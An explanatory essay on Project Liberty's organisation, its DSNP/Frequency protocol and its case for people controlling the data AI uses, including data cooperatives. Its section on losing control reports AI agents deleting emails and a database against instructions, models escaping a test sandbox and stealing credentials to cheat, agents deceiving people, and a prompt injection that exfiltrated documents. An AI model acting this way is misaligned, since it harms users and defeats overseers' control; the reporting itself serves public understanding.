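# Project Liberty's advocacy on AI governance, data agency and a fair data economy

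## What Project Liberty is and how it came to work on AI

Project Liberty is an American initiative that builds software, funds research and campaigns for laws. It wants people, rather than technology companies, to control the data about them. Frank McCourt, a businessman whose family company works in real estate, sport, media and technology, founded it in 2019 and launched it publicly in June 2021. It first focused on social media. By January 2026 it had reframed its work around AI, and it now wants people to have a say over the data that companies use to train and run AI systems.

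Three terms come up often in this work. Data agency means a person's practical power to decide who uses data about them, for what purpose and on what terms. A consent box that nobody can refuse offers a formal choice but gives people very little agency. Data portability means the ability to take one's data from one service to another, for instance by downloading an archive of photos and uploading it somewhere else, though the archive doesn't update after the download. Interoperability goes further by letting separate services exchange data and work together continuously, the way a customer of one email provider can write to a customer of any other.

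### Money and organisation

Most of the known money is McCourt's own. Axios' *MeWe to join Project Liberty's internet protocol* (2022) put his personal investment at more than $150 million and reported that he was looking to raise another $150 million. In January 2024 McCourt Global, the family company, said he had committed $500 million to nonprofit and commercial work. That figure is a promise in a press release, which did not divide it between the two kinds of work or state how much he had spent.

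The structure has changed several times. A few months after the 2021 launch, Project Liberty became a US charity with 501(c)(3) status, while McCourt Global ran a separate technology business, Amplica Labs. In January 2024 McCourt put both under the Project Liberty name and hired Tomicah Tillemann as president. Tillemann had advised two secretaries of state and then run digital asset policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

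Project Liberty's present structure dates from January 2026, when McCourt Global's *Project Liberty Announces Leadership and Organizational Updates* set out three parts. Project Liberty Labs is a commercial technology business, with Joe Riley as chief executive and Braxton Woodham as president. The Project Liberty Institute is a nonprofit that handles research, university partnerships and international policy work. Tillemann is its president, and Jeb Bell runs it day to day as executive director. Lara Galinsky is executive director of the Project Liberty Alliance, which McCourt Global describes as a network of more than 175 companies, policy groups and educational institutions, without giving it a legal form of its own.

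McCourt Global describes the Institute as independent, but the organisations are closely linked. Riley is also chief financial officer and chief operating officer of McCourt Global. Labs develops the protocol at the centre of the effort, and the Institute looks after it. The plan for 2026 put "new commercial AI products" next to deeper policy advocacy, so one arm may end up selling products that become more valuable if the other gets the laws it wants. This possible financial interest is relevant when reading the advocacy, but it is not evidence of bad faith, and many causes have a founder with a stake in them.

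### One user's path through DSNP and Frequency

The protocol is the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol, or DSNP, an open standard that lets different apps share one user-controlled identity and list of contacts. DSNP's developers released the first version in September 2021. Project Liberty built Frequency to store DSNP's records. Frequency is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, and it runs as part of a larger network of blockchains called Polkadot. In principle, no single company owns or controls DSNP, but its first open, community-led governance framework arrived only in April 2026, four and a half years after the first release.

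Suppose a woman named Nadia joins a social app that uses all this. Signing up gives her a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key lets her sign instructions with a signature others cannot forge, and the public key lets anybody check it. Frequency then records her account as a long number. DSNP's *Identity* requires that number to start out unconnected to her real name. The app may still know who she is, because it can ask for a verified email address or phone number at sign-in.

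Nadia's contacts are stored on Frequency, attached to the number, and DSNP's *Graph* sorts them into three kinds. Anyone can see her public follows. Her private follows are encrypted, so even the person she follows cannot see them. Private connections are mutual, like friendships. Nadia and her friend each keep an encrypted half of the record and a coded marker that only the two of them can recognise. Because space on a blockchain is expensive, each of Nadia's posts goes out as an "announcement" containing a link to the content and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content that would expose any later alteration.

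Nadia can use the private key to publish or delete content, change her contacts, add more keys or permanently retire the identity. Whoever controls a DSNP identity's keys effectively owns it, so a thief who got her private key could do the same things.

She delegates to the app so that she doesn't have to sign every "like" herself. When she signs in, the app requests permission to submit particular types of post and data on her behalf. She signs the request, and the app sends it to Frequency before the signature expires. The app can then submit those types of post and data for her, and anyone can check which app was responsible for which action.

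When she leaves the app, she revokes its permission to post or edit in her name. Her number and contacts stay on Frequency. She signs a new permission for a second app, where the same contacts are available. On a conventional network, the contacts would be in the company's own database and she would have to rebuild the list. She could also have used both apps at once with the same list, which is why DSNP's *Overview* calls the data "not just portable between applications, but fully interoperable".

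### What stays outside the user's control

The permissions that Nadia grants and revokes cover writing data, not reading it. Under the DSNP specification, anyone on the network can read any user's data, though some of it may be encrypted. Her public posts and public follows are therefore open to everyone, including companies that collect text to train AI models. Someone whose main worry is AI training gets no more protection on this network than on the open web.

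Encryption only partly protects the private lists. To show Nadia her private contacts, an app needs the key that decrypts them, and Project Liberty Labs' developer guide, *Getting the Login Result from SIWF*, says developers must store that key. If she later revokes the app's permission to post, the stored key still works, so the app could go on decrypting her list until she published a new key and had the list encrypted again with it. Even then, the company would still know who her contacts had been.

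Everything the app posted for her while it had permission also remains valid after revocation, so she has to withdraw unwanted posts one at a time or retire the whole identity. Withdrawing a post issues a public notice that it should count as deleted, but does not remove copies that others have already made.

The user data that every DSNP system must support consists of contacts, keys and links to profiles. It does not include how long Nadia lingered on a video, what she searched for or what the app has inferred about her, so that information stays with the app that gathered it. The app also decides what to show her. DSNP therefore gives her solid agency over her identity and contacts, but not much over the behavioural record that advertising and recommendation systems use.

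The freedom to leave an app is only as useful as the alternatives available, and a single app was Frequency's main user in its first years.

### Who the 16 million users are

In the January 2026 announcement, McCourt Global credited Project Liberty with "securing data for more than 16 million users on Frequency". It did not break the number down by app or describe the users as active.

According to earlier counts, the first two million or so came almost entirely from MeWe, a social network that presents itself as a private alternative to Facebook and agreed in September 2022 to move to DSNP. McCourt told Axios that this was "huge validation of the project". His company had just put $15 million into MeWe, as part of a $27 million funding round that accompanied the deal, so the move was somewhat weaker validation than he suggested.

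MeWe counted about 170,000 active users on Frequency in November 2023. Two months later, McCourt Global's *Amplica Labs and MeWe Celebrate Migration of 500K Users* (2024) reported half a million active users. The total passed one million in August 2024, but these users were no longer described as active. According to McCourt Global's *Frequency Blockchain Celebrates Over 1 Million Users in Partnership with MeWe*, only about 530,000 of them controlled their own list of contacts. Giving users that control is the purpose of DSNP, so roughly half of the users on the chain did not yet have its main benefit. MeWe (2024) reported 1.4 million users in November. Jakobson's *With $20 Billion TikTok Bid, Project Liberty Wants to Port 170 Million* put the number at about two million in early 2025.

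So the count grew eightfold, by 14 million people, in less than a year. The most likely explanation is a wholesale transfer of MeWe's old accounts. MeWe has advertised about 20 million registered users since 2022, so this would give a total of about the right size, but it remains a guess without a breakdown. Another possible source is WeAre8, a social network that shares its advertising revenue with users, which announced that it would connect to Frequency (WeAre8, 2024).

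The only outside check raises doubts about the claim. In *What happened to Frequency's active accounts?*, a thread on Polkadot's public forum, a user asked why the chain's daily active accounts had dropped from nearly 100,000 to nearly zero within a few months. An analyst from the team behind the activity charts replied that the team had ruled out a data error and that the decline "appears genuine". In the analyst's daily figures, the part of Frequency that stores contacts and other user data logged 200,212 events on 8 September 2025, 6,367 on 10 September, and none from 11 September until the figures end on 22 September. The part that DSNP's *Operations* identifies as handling identities and permissions fell from 3,357 events on 8 September to 29 on 10 September.

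These are counts of events, not people. Someone could scroll through MeWe all day without adding a record to the blockchain, and a software change can lower the count while usage stays the same, as happened on another Polkadot chain the analyst mentioned. The Frequency team had not answered the analyst's request for an explanation.

Growing from two million users to 16 million between early 2025 and January 2026 would take an average of more than 40,000 new accounts a day. In the three days before the September collapse, the identity part of the chain recorded about 3,200 events of all kinds a day. Each new account should leave at least one event there, so either the growth came in bulk at some other time, or "users" means something looser than people who signed up. The safest reading is that 16 million is the number of accounts for which Frequency holds a record. It is unknown how many people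 use those accounts in a given month, and the September figures suggest that few of them were doing anything on the chain itself.

### From social media to AI

Publications by McCourt and his organisations show when the subject changed. When McCourt Global announced Tillemann's appointment in January 2024, McCourt spoke of the exploitation of social media users, threats to democracy and "a youth mental health crisis", but did not mention AI. Two months later he published *Our Biggest Fight*, written with the journalist Michael Casey, which made his case for a different internet to general readers. Its subtitle refers to reclaiming "liberty, humanity, and dignity in the digital age".

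The most ambitious attempt to put that case into practice was a bid for TikTok, which still concerned social media. Congress had voted to shut TikTok down in the United States on national security grounds unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. McCourt assembled a group of bidders that included the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian and the investor Kevin O'Leary, and the group reportedly offered $20 billion. It planned to move TikTok's 170 million American users onto Frequency in stages. Sheila Warren, then chief executive of the Institute, called the bid a moonshot, but told Jakobson that Project Liberty had already shown with MeWe that such a move could work, at the scale of "a couple of million users".

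The bid for TikTok failed. Other investors took the controlling stake and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to a July 2026 Techdirt article by Mike Masnick, who is scathing about the deal. TikTok's users carried on with the same app, and the sale gave them no new way to take their contacts elsewhere.

By January 2026, McCourt was justifying the reorganisation by the spread of "agentic AI", or AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often with access to the user's accounts and a lasting memory of the user. On its website, Project Liberty now describes its purpose as advancing human agency "in an AI-powered world". It says it started with infrastructure because people cannot regain control of their data without common standards for identity and connection, and that the same foundation will help "manage our interactions with AI agents".

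Some of this connection between DSNP and AI is hindsight. The DSNP specification is meant to address censorship, viral misinformation and the power of a few near-monopolies over social life online. A social app on DSNP does resemble an AI agent, since each acts for a person under a permission that the person ought to be able to withdraw. But DSNP's permissions cover posting and maintaining contact lists, while an agent that handles someone's mail and calendar is useful, and risky, mainly because of what it reads and remembers. DSNP gives users the least control over reading.

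## The argument that people should control the data AI uses

McCourt makes his case about AI in interviews and op-eds rather than as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises.

1. AI depends on data that people produce. McCourt told CNBC in November 2023 that generative AI is "a fancy name for a more powerful usage of our data", as Kharpal reported in *A growing number of tech execs ... think AI is giving Big Tech 'inordinate' power*.
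2. A few companies hold that data. In the same interview he said there are "basically five companies that have all the data", without naming them.
3. Holding it gives those companies power over people and markets. Control over personal data is "the central source of power and influence in the modern world", McCourt wrote in *Personal data is the new battleground for democracy* (2026).
4. If people controlled the data, that power would spread. The Project Liberty Institute, under Tillemann, develops open protocols meant to let people use AI models while keeping control of their data, and to stop any one company or government from controlling the infrastructure.

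The argument's weakness is that it uses "data" in two senses. Language models learn to write largely from text on the open web, while platforms get their power over people from data on their purchases, messages and searches. A company can have plenty of one kind and little of the other. McCourt predicted to CNBC that without changes "only these same platforms will prevail", but that has not happened. OpenAI had no social network, search engine or online shop when it built ChatGPT, which now has more than 700 million weekly users, according to Project Liberty.

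McCourt has since made a stronger argument. At a conference in October 2025, he said that the equivalent of the social graph (a person's list of contacts) would be "our AI context, the context we share with an LLM", according to Zuckerman's (2025) live notes, *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data at Govern or be Governed*. ChatGPT's owner does hold a great deal of that context.

### Making apps accept the user's terms

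McCourt and Michael Casey, his co-author on *Our Biggest Fight*, argue in The Information op-ed *How to Regain Control Over Your Data* that users should stop accepting contracts from apps and instead "require them to sign our terms and conditions". McCourt told Fortune (2024) that people could then opt in to selling their data to advertisers.

Nadia, the user from the previous section, might set terms that let an app show her posts to friends, forbid it to train AI on them, and require it to delete her location after a month. The app could accept her terms or turn her away. If every popular app turned her away, she would have to go back to accepting theirs, so the proposal needs either a law that obliges apps to deal with her or enough users acting together that turning them away would be expensive for apps.

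McCourt and Casey's favourite precedent supports using legislation to give people control of their data. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 let customers keep their phone numbers when they changed provider, which weakened the regional companies' grip on their markets. McCourt had encountered the problem while helping to build RCN, a challenger phone company that people were reluctant to join if it meant giving up their number. Customers didn't have to negotiate for their numbers, because Congress ordered the companies to release them.

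A phone number is also much easier to hand over than a personal history. Once the number moves, the old company can't use it, whereas an app can send Nadia's history to a rival and keep a copy. She would need a way to check that the app had kept its promise not to train on her history, which a signed contract doesn't provide.

McCourt's idea of ownership contains a further tension. According to Zuckerman, he called data "our personhood" and a human right, "and also a property right". People can sell property, and if many of them sold the same rights to the same few buyers, they would earn some money, but power would remain roughly as concentrated as before.

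### Public text used in training

Websites, government publications, research papers and Wikipedia supply much of the text that developers use to train AI models. Website operators mostly control permission to use this text. They can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but someone who posts on a forum has no such file for her posts. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, notes that EU copyright law requires developers to respect machine-readable refusals, while in the United States compliance is voluntary.

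The money also goes to publishers. News Corp signed a $250 million deal with OpenAI in 2024, and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare is piloting a system that lets publishers charge AI companies for each visit, as Project Liberty's *Who pays for the future of the web?* (2025) describes. Neither arrangement directly pays the people who comment on articles. Being able to move their public comments to another service also gives them little control, since anyone can already copy the text.

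Deleting data from a trained model is harder still. During training, the model processes a passage and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, each parameter has been shaped by many passages. Subtracting one passage's adjustment wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without that passage, because every later adjustment built on the earlier ones and would also have been slightly different.

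A developer can remove Nadia's post from its collection, and the next model trained from scratch will not learn from it, provided nobody has reposted it elsewhere. This does not change the existing model. Removing the post's influence exactly would require retraining that model from scratch without it. Researchers are looking for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, but Castro describes these as experimental and not yet a practical way to comply with a law. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, and some regulators have indicated that this right may apply to AI models, but how a developer would carry out such a request is unsettled.

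### Records that platforms hold

Most people think of "their data" as personal records. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), Uber and Expedia hold people's travel patterns, Amazon their purchases, Meta their social networks and Google their search history. Conversations with chatbots now belong on that list.

Here a user can give or refuse permission, though companies set the default. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025 and found that all six train on users' chats unless the user objects. Project Liberty's *You signed an AI privacy policy. What did you agree to?* (2026) backs the study's recommendation that companies should have to ask first. It also warns that opting out usually affects only future training, and that removing data from existing systems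 may be impossible, for the reason given above. A conversation that a user deletes from her account may already have been used to train a model.

People can move their records, but doing so is often pointless. A downloaded list of every post someone has liked is of little use unless another service can read it. Many records also concern more than one person. If Nadia takes a message thread to a new app, her friend's messages go with it, and the principle that people should control their data doesn't settle which of them decides whether the thread can be moved.

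Project Liberty has itself questioned whether ownership is the right aim. In a February 2025 newsletter, it contrasted the question of who owns personal data with the view that the real issue is "that it exists at all". That view is an argument for collecting less data, which portability alone does not ensure, because a company can meet every demand for portability and still expand its collection.

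### The memory an AI agent keeps

An agent's memory is the newest of these kinds of data, and the one where giving people control could have the most effect. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a basic chatbot starts each session with an empty one. Memory features save selected facts outside the model and load them into the window later. Google's Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026, does something similar with material from a user's Gmail, photos and searches.

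The saved facts are stored outside the model's parameters, so once they are deleted, the next session runs without them. Deletion does not work for facts that the agent has already passed to another service, or for conversations that the company has also used for training.

It is hard for people to know what there is to delete. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a physical therapist. When the same person later applies for disability accommodations, the agent uses the earlier request to recommend insurance, without anyone telling it to. New America wants dashboards where people can view, edit and delete what an agent has stored. It puts these ahead of portability, since people who move a memory they cannot inspect still don't know what is in it.

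The central concern of Project Liberty's *Your data is AI's memory*, published in February 2026, is that a memory that improves with use also makes an agent harder to leave. It proposes a "user-governed layer" between people and AI systems that would limit what each system receives. Within weeks, Project Liberty described a much simpler way to leave. Anthropic had begun promoting a feature that gives users a prompt to paste into their current chatbot, asking it to write down everything it knows about them. They then paste the answer into the memory settings of Anthropic's model, Claude. Project Liberty's *Is AI working for you (or are you working for it)?* concludes that AI may be easier to leave than social media was.

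That is a real concession, but the old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it. The export also contains only what the chatbot writes when asked, so the user can't easily tell what is missing.

Controlling an agent's memory does not ensure that the agent acts in the user's interests, either. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive hotel because it is affiliated with the agent's operator, without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. The user could have full control of her data and still overpay. The paper proposes a legal duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client, starting in fields such as health care and finance. The duty would fall on the companies that build and run the agent, since software has no assets and cannot be sued. Companies would have to disclose commercial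 ties, avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests, and get informed consent before using an agent's data for anything beyond the task, including training.

Project Liberty has reached a similar view. The Institute works with Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on Loyal Agents, a research project to define what agents owe consumers. This is a sensible addition, but it is also an admission that the four premises are incomplete, because a company's power over an agent's user comes partly from what it knows about her and partly from writing the agent's instructions.

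### Data or computing power

If the power of AI companies comes mainly from chips, data centres and the money to pay for them, giving people control of their data will not spread that power very far. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, shares McCourt's view that AI is a struggle over power. But its recommendations focus much more on physical infrastructure, which data ownership does not address. In a 2025 report, the institute urged campaigners to fight data centre construction and pointed to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism had led to pauses. It also wants the public to know how much tax revenue communities give up to attract data centres.

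In early 2026, Claude reached number one in the app store after Anthropic promoted a feature that let users import their memories from other companies' AI, as McCourt had wanted. A controversy over Anthropic's and OpenAI's government contracts was also driving people to switch. Those who switched still used a model from one of the few companies able to build the most advanced ones, and Project Liberty asks in the same newsletter whether someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has really reclaimed any power. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular that winter, has the same limitation. People can run and modify the agent themselves, but it relies on existing language models.

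Project Liberty's best reply is that models are becoming interchangeable. New America argues that as models converge in performance, the advantage shifts to whichever company knows the user best, and that a rival with an equally good model can't compete for someone whose whole history is held by another company. Portable memory could break up the market if many companies can offer a good enough model. If only three or four can, people would get a choice among those few, which is worth having but much less than the redistribution of power that McCourt describes.

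Castro cites a count, published in April 2025, of 40 notable AI models from the United States, 15 from China and three from the European Union, and suggests that Europe's stricter data rules may be part of the reason. Differences in investment and access to chips would produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't settle whether stricter data rules slow AI development.

### Whether limits on training data protect incumbents

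A rule requiring consent for all training data would favor today's leading companies, which have already trained on the open web for years. They would keep their models, while newcomers would need permission to use the same data. Licensing has a similar effect, because a company that can pay $250 million for one publisher's archive has an advantage over one that can't. Castro adds that the documentation and risk assessments required by European law burden start-ups most, and that developers may move to countries with looser rules.

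Project Liberty accepts part of this. It warned in September 2025 that new business models for the web could restrict access to valuable content. It still wants regulators to enforce intellectual property rights against AI companies, but it has not worked out a solution for small developers who cannot afford the licences.

The objection is much weaker against portability, which tends to help challengers because a right to take one's AI memory to a new company lowers the barrier to entry. Anthropic promoted memory import because it wanted a rival's customers. Project Liberty would have a stronger case if it separated portability more clearly from a requirement to license the whole web, which makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

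### Rules for what goes in or what comes out

Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and argues that governments should regulate harmful outputs instead of training data. Under Castro's proposal, if a model reveals someone's private medical details, the law would treat this like any other unauthorised disclosure. Developers would get legal protection if they respected websites' opt-out signals, filtered sensitive personal information before training and described their data in general terms.

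One of his reasons is that nobody can reliably remove a record's influence after training, which he takes to show that policing the inputs is impractical. It seems at least as good a reason to ask permission before training, since a later refusal wouldn't work. McCourt made this reply in general terms in April 2026. In Semafor's *Billionaire philanthropist warns US democracy 'won't survive' AI race* (2026), he compared AI companies to a builder who opens an airport and calls in the engineers once the planes are crashing.

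The gap between them is narrower than it first appears, because two of Castro's three conditions concern inputs and his proposal covers only publicly available data. His approach is more practical for public text, where individual consent is close to unworkable. It does little for chat logs, where a company knows whose consent to seek.

With agents, it can be too late to act after a harmful output. The security firm PromptArmor got Anthropic's agent Cowork to send private financial documents to a stranger by hiding instructions in material the agent read. Denying the agent access to the documents would have prevented this, while a penalty afterwards would not have brought real documents back. Castro recognises that agents shift the problem to how a system uses the access people have given it, but he recommends voluntary transparency norms for agents rather than limits on access.

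### Losing control of the systems themselves

Many AI researchers worry most that advanced systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to stop or correct them. On this view, who owns an AI system matters less than whether anyone can control it. McCourt touches on the danger in his 2026 op-ed when he complains of agents with "inadequate alignment safeguards", meaning weak protection against a system acting contrary to what people want. His remedy is still to return data to individuals and build open systems that the public sector and civil society govern. Project Liberty has also publicised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it doesn't dismiss the concern.

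Recent incidents suggest that data permissions protect people when software separate from the AI agent enforces them. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. Data control could have helped her only if her email service had let the agent read emails but not delete them. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a client database after someone had told it to read only. According to the logs, it ran commands outside its intended permissions.

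Other cases have nothing to do with consent over personal data. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, stolen credentials and used an unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on the test. The following month the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount both incidents, along with an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to hack their targets. The models in these cases could have done the same things even if everyone whose data went into them had agreed and been paid fairly.

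Data control would also fail to address the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, and most harm to people who never used the system. It could even conflict with the other goal. McCourt wants open-source systems that no single company controls, but once a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. He cites OpenClaw as a warning about agents with too much freedom, yet OpenClaw is open-source and acts on permissions that its users chose to give.

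People working on alignment, in turn, neglect the question of whom an agent works for. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* treats this question as separate from alignment, and the hotel booking shows why. That agent did exactly what its operator wanted, so a laboratory testing for loss of control would have found nothing wrong with it.

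## The proposals for a fair data economy

Project Liberty uses the term "fair data economy" for an economy in which people control the data about them and share in the value others make from it. The Project Liberty Institute's blueprint *Toward a Fair Data Economy* (Fehlinger, Bell and colleagues, November 2024) sets out how to build one.

The blueprint came out of a task force of 18 economists, investors, officials and campaigners from more than ten countries. They included Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics that autumn, and Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation. The group held six online sessions between August and November. Before each one, members answered questions in writing, and the Institute's staff removed the names and looked for points of agreement.

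Staff then wrote the blueprint, and the views in it are the Institute's own. According to a disclaimer, members' participation "does not imply endorsement" of everything in it. The blueprint often uses the phrase "the Task Force believes" without identifying which members hold the belief. Acemoglu's presence on the list, for example, is not evidence that he supports legal ownership of data.

Members imagined the year 2040, then worked backwards to what would have to happen first. They describe that year through a day in the life of a fictional woman called Anjana. Her news feed follows preferences she controls and does not track her. A health cooperative uses AI on DNA samples and live readings from 724 million volunteers in 71 countries, who keep a stake in the resulting medical advances. In the evening she checks her investments in "data trust funds", which pool people's data rights and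 pay a return.

The Institute made 17 recommendations for a fair data economy, which it wanted carried out within 12 to 24 months. Five concern new businesses and include start-up incubators and an early-stage fund. Another five concern digital infrastructure, mainly shared systems for proving identity and exchanging data. These include an economic impact study and a guidebook for policymakers. Three concern policy and four concern investment. Some of the 17 involve lobbying the G7, the G20 and the UN.

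The Institute estimates that the market could be worth several trillion dollars by 2040. It shows no calculation for this, and in recommendation 10 it asks for a study that could provide one.

### Why regulation alone won't do it

According to Fehlinger and colleagues, members agreed especially strongly that competition policy and regulation alone will not bring about a fair data economy. One reason is that regulators act late. A later Institute paper cites the US antitrust case against Meta, which reached trial more than a decade after the company bought Instagram. The blueprint therefore asks governments to pay for infrastructure, pass laws on data ownership, and reward businesses that handle data differently. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new services under a regulator's supervision.

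The word "alone" makes the claim hard to dispute. But the recommendations go further than the claim, because none of the 17 calls for a law requiring existing platforms to exchange data with rivals. Anjana's world depends on that exchange, and McCourt's phone-number precedent rested on a legal order of this kind. A start-up with an excellent protocol still can't reach Nadia's friends on a platform that refuses to connect to it, and neither an incubator nor a venture fund will make the platform connect.

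### A model law for owning data

Recommendation 13 comes closest to proposing new legal rights. It called for an international group of experts to produce a model framework in 2025, covering who owns data, who decides on its use, and how people share in the proceeds. The group would build on existing law where it could, draft model legislation, and propose rules for running bodies such as data cooperatives. Selected jurisdictions would then test the framework before the Institute and its allies promoted it internationally.

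The recommendation leaves the hard questions to the experts, including who owns derived data, the conclusions that a company draws from what it collects. Suppose a shopping app infers from Nadia's purchases that she is about to move house. She can forbid the app to use that inference if it belongs to her. But if it belongs to the company, she owns only her purchase records, and the company keeps the inference, which is the part advertisers will pay for.

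Another question is how to pay people whose data goes into training AI. Paying them in proportion to their contributions would require measuring each contribution, which is difficult for the same reason that deleting one from a trained model is. Governments could avoid measuring contributions by charging AI companies a levy and dividing the money equally. That might be a good policy, but it would be closer to a tax than to ownership, since someone who had never posted anything would get the same amount as Nadia.

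The experts also had to reconcile individual and collective rights, which is the hardest problem for the idea of owning one's data.

### Shared data and small payments

*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) concludes that individual consent is often an inadequate basis for handling data ethically, because one person's data can reveal information about others. A group photo contains information about everyone in it, and a person who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it. The paper calls this the "shared-blanket" problem.

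Individual ownership makes the problem worse in one respect, because someone who owns their genetic data outright can sell it, along with the information it contains about their relatives. Giving every relative a veto would protect them, but a medical researcher would then need the whole family's permission to use one person's data.

The other difficulty is that each person's payment could be small. Suppose AI companies paid $10 billion a year for personal data, divided equally among one billion people. Each person would get $10 a year, before subtracting the cost of identifying and paying them. If the companies paid ten times as much, each person would still get only $100 a year.

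Web browsers offer a rough check against real payments. According to figures cited by Nicole and colleagues, Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year over Safari, which has 18% of the browser market, and pays Mozilla about $500 million over Firefox, which has 3%. If five billion people use browsers and market share roughly follows the number of users, that is about $22 a year for each Safari user and $3 for each Firefox user. These payments are for search traffic, not data, but they come from one of the most profitable uses of people's online behaviour.

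The Institute heard much the same from the 16 experts it interviewed for an initial report by Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues in January 2025. Primavera de Filippi, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, said that "the business model of individual data is not a good business model". She thought collective data was better, provided its owners bargained together and buyers could check its accuracy.

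By July 2025 the Institute was describing data as a collective resource and criticising its treatment as a commodity. This is in tension with the blueprint from eight months earlier, in which people in 2040 have "true ownership" of their data and decide how to monetise it.

### How a data cooperative works

A data cooperative is an organisation owned by its members that pools their data and decides or negotiates on their behalf how the data is used. The Institute wrote its July 2025 report on data cooperatives with the Decentralization Research Center, which campaigns for decentralised technology. Most of the report's case studies were written by people involved in the projects described, so they are better evidence of how the projects are meant to work than of how well they work.

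User Cooperative, an American start-up building a web browser, has the most explicit rules. People become members and move their bookmarks, passwords and history into the browser. The cooperative collects data as they browse, subject to their privacy settings and a policy that members control. Each member has one vote for each seat on the board and one on any question put to the membership, such as a change to the privacy policy or a sale of the company. A simple majority of those voting decides.

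Members share the profits according to how much they use the browser. If Nadia accounts for one millionth of the clicks in a year and the cooperative makes a $10 million profit, she gets $10. Clicks include viewing an advert and reloading a page, so the formula rewards people for spending more time online, even though the movement objects to addictive design.

Members can't vote until the cooperative has 1.5 million members and $15 million in cumulative revenue, a delay meant to prevent an early takeover. Those thresholds work out to $10 in total revenue per member, before costs. When the report came out, the browser did not yet have a public test version.

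The Credit Union Data Exchange, set up in 2023, shows how organisations might pool and sell data. Credit unions are banks owned by their customers, and most are too small to learn much from their own records. Each one uploads data through its own secure system, and the exchange removes identifying details and combines the rest. Members can then compare their performance and spot regional trends. Approved outsiders, such as retailers and investors, can pay for access to the combined data. Their fees cover running costs, and the credit unions share what is left.

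This is a more convincing business than paying people for clicks, because the member credit unions want the combined data for themselves and don't depend on finding a buyer. But it gives little direct agency to the customers whose bank records are pooled. Credit union executives hold every board seat, and any income goes to the credit unions. Customers have to rely on their credit unions to pass on the benefit and represent their views.

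Other cooperatives have struggled to find buyers. Salus.coop, a Catalan cooperative that pooled members' health data, is the nearest real counterpart to the one in Anjana's story. Drug companies already had the data they could make money from and didn't want to pay for what Salus could add, such as data on members' air quality and social circumstances. Driver's Seat, a cooperative for ride-hailing drivers, was financially unsustainable, and most of its services continued under a different legal structure. The initial report describes both failures. The final report lists both among the better-known examples of data cooperatives without mentioning why they ran into difficulty.

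### What collective control adds

The best answer to the $10 problem is that people who pool their data can do more with the money, and can ask for things other than money. In the hypothetical above, a cooperative with a million members would receive $10 million a year. That would pay for lawyers and technical auditors whom no member could afford alone. As a condition of any deal, the cooperative could also demand that a company delete records after a month or accept inspections.

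Nicole and colleagues point to farming and electricity as precedents for data cooperatives. In the 1930s, rural Americans formed cooperatives to bring in electricity, and member-owned utilities now supply 42 million people. Federal loans made this possible, which supports the Institute's case for public help. Those cooperatives also had a product that every household wanted and would pay for each month, while most data cooperatives are still looking for one.

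A cooperative's bargaining power depends on whether it can withhold data. It can refuse to release a private archive of farm records, but it can't withhold public posts that AI companies have already copied or chat logs stored on a company's servers. Participants in a workshop that Project Liberty Institute held between the two reports seem to have recognised this. Their proposals included stronger consumer data rights and interoperability standards, according to the Institute's *From Theory to Action*. Cooperatives may therefore need the kind of regulation that the blueprint plays down.

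Voting doesn't fully solve the problem of shared data either. If Nadia's brother joins a genetic data cooperative and she doesn't, its members can vote to share his DNA without asking her. If she joins and loses the vote, the majority decides for her. A data trust, in which a trustee manages data under a legal duty to act in the group's interests, could protect her without a vote, though she would have less say. Nicole and colleagues suggest combining the two by making a cooperative the trustee. That would help its members, but the cooperative's legal duty would have to be wider to protect relatives who never joined.

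Cooperatives also depend on their members taking part. The academic review *Data Cooperatives* (2025) treats member engagement as one of the main challenges, along with coordination and growth. Few people will read a data licensing proposal for the sake of $10 a year, and when most members don't participate, a small group decides for everyone.

### Infrastructure for data agency

People need technical means to exercise their rights. The Institute worked on this with the Global Solutions Initiative, a nonprofit that supplies research to the G7 and G20. *Digital Infrastructure Solutions to Empower Citizens* (Nicole, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-stage toolkit for governments. A government first reviews its existing systems and considers whether it needs a new one. It then decides how open the system should be, whether to use local or global standards, and who should govern it.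 In the third stage, it adds safeguards such as independent oversight, limits on data collection and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, it works to earn people's trust in the system and teaches them to use it.

The toolkit favours open standards and governance that includes civil society. Its main models are X-Road, the Estonian software that lets separate organisations exchange data, and India Stack, a set of identity and payment systems that handles 8.6 billion mobile payments a month. It also describes failures. Kenya suspended a digital identity scheme after legal challenges over privacy and exclusion. In India, 113 million of the 540 million bank accounts opened under a government programme are inactive.

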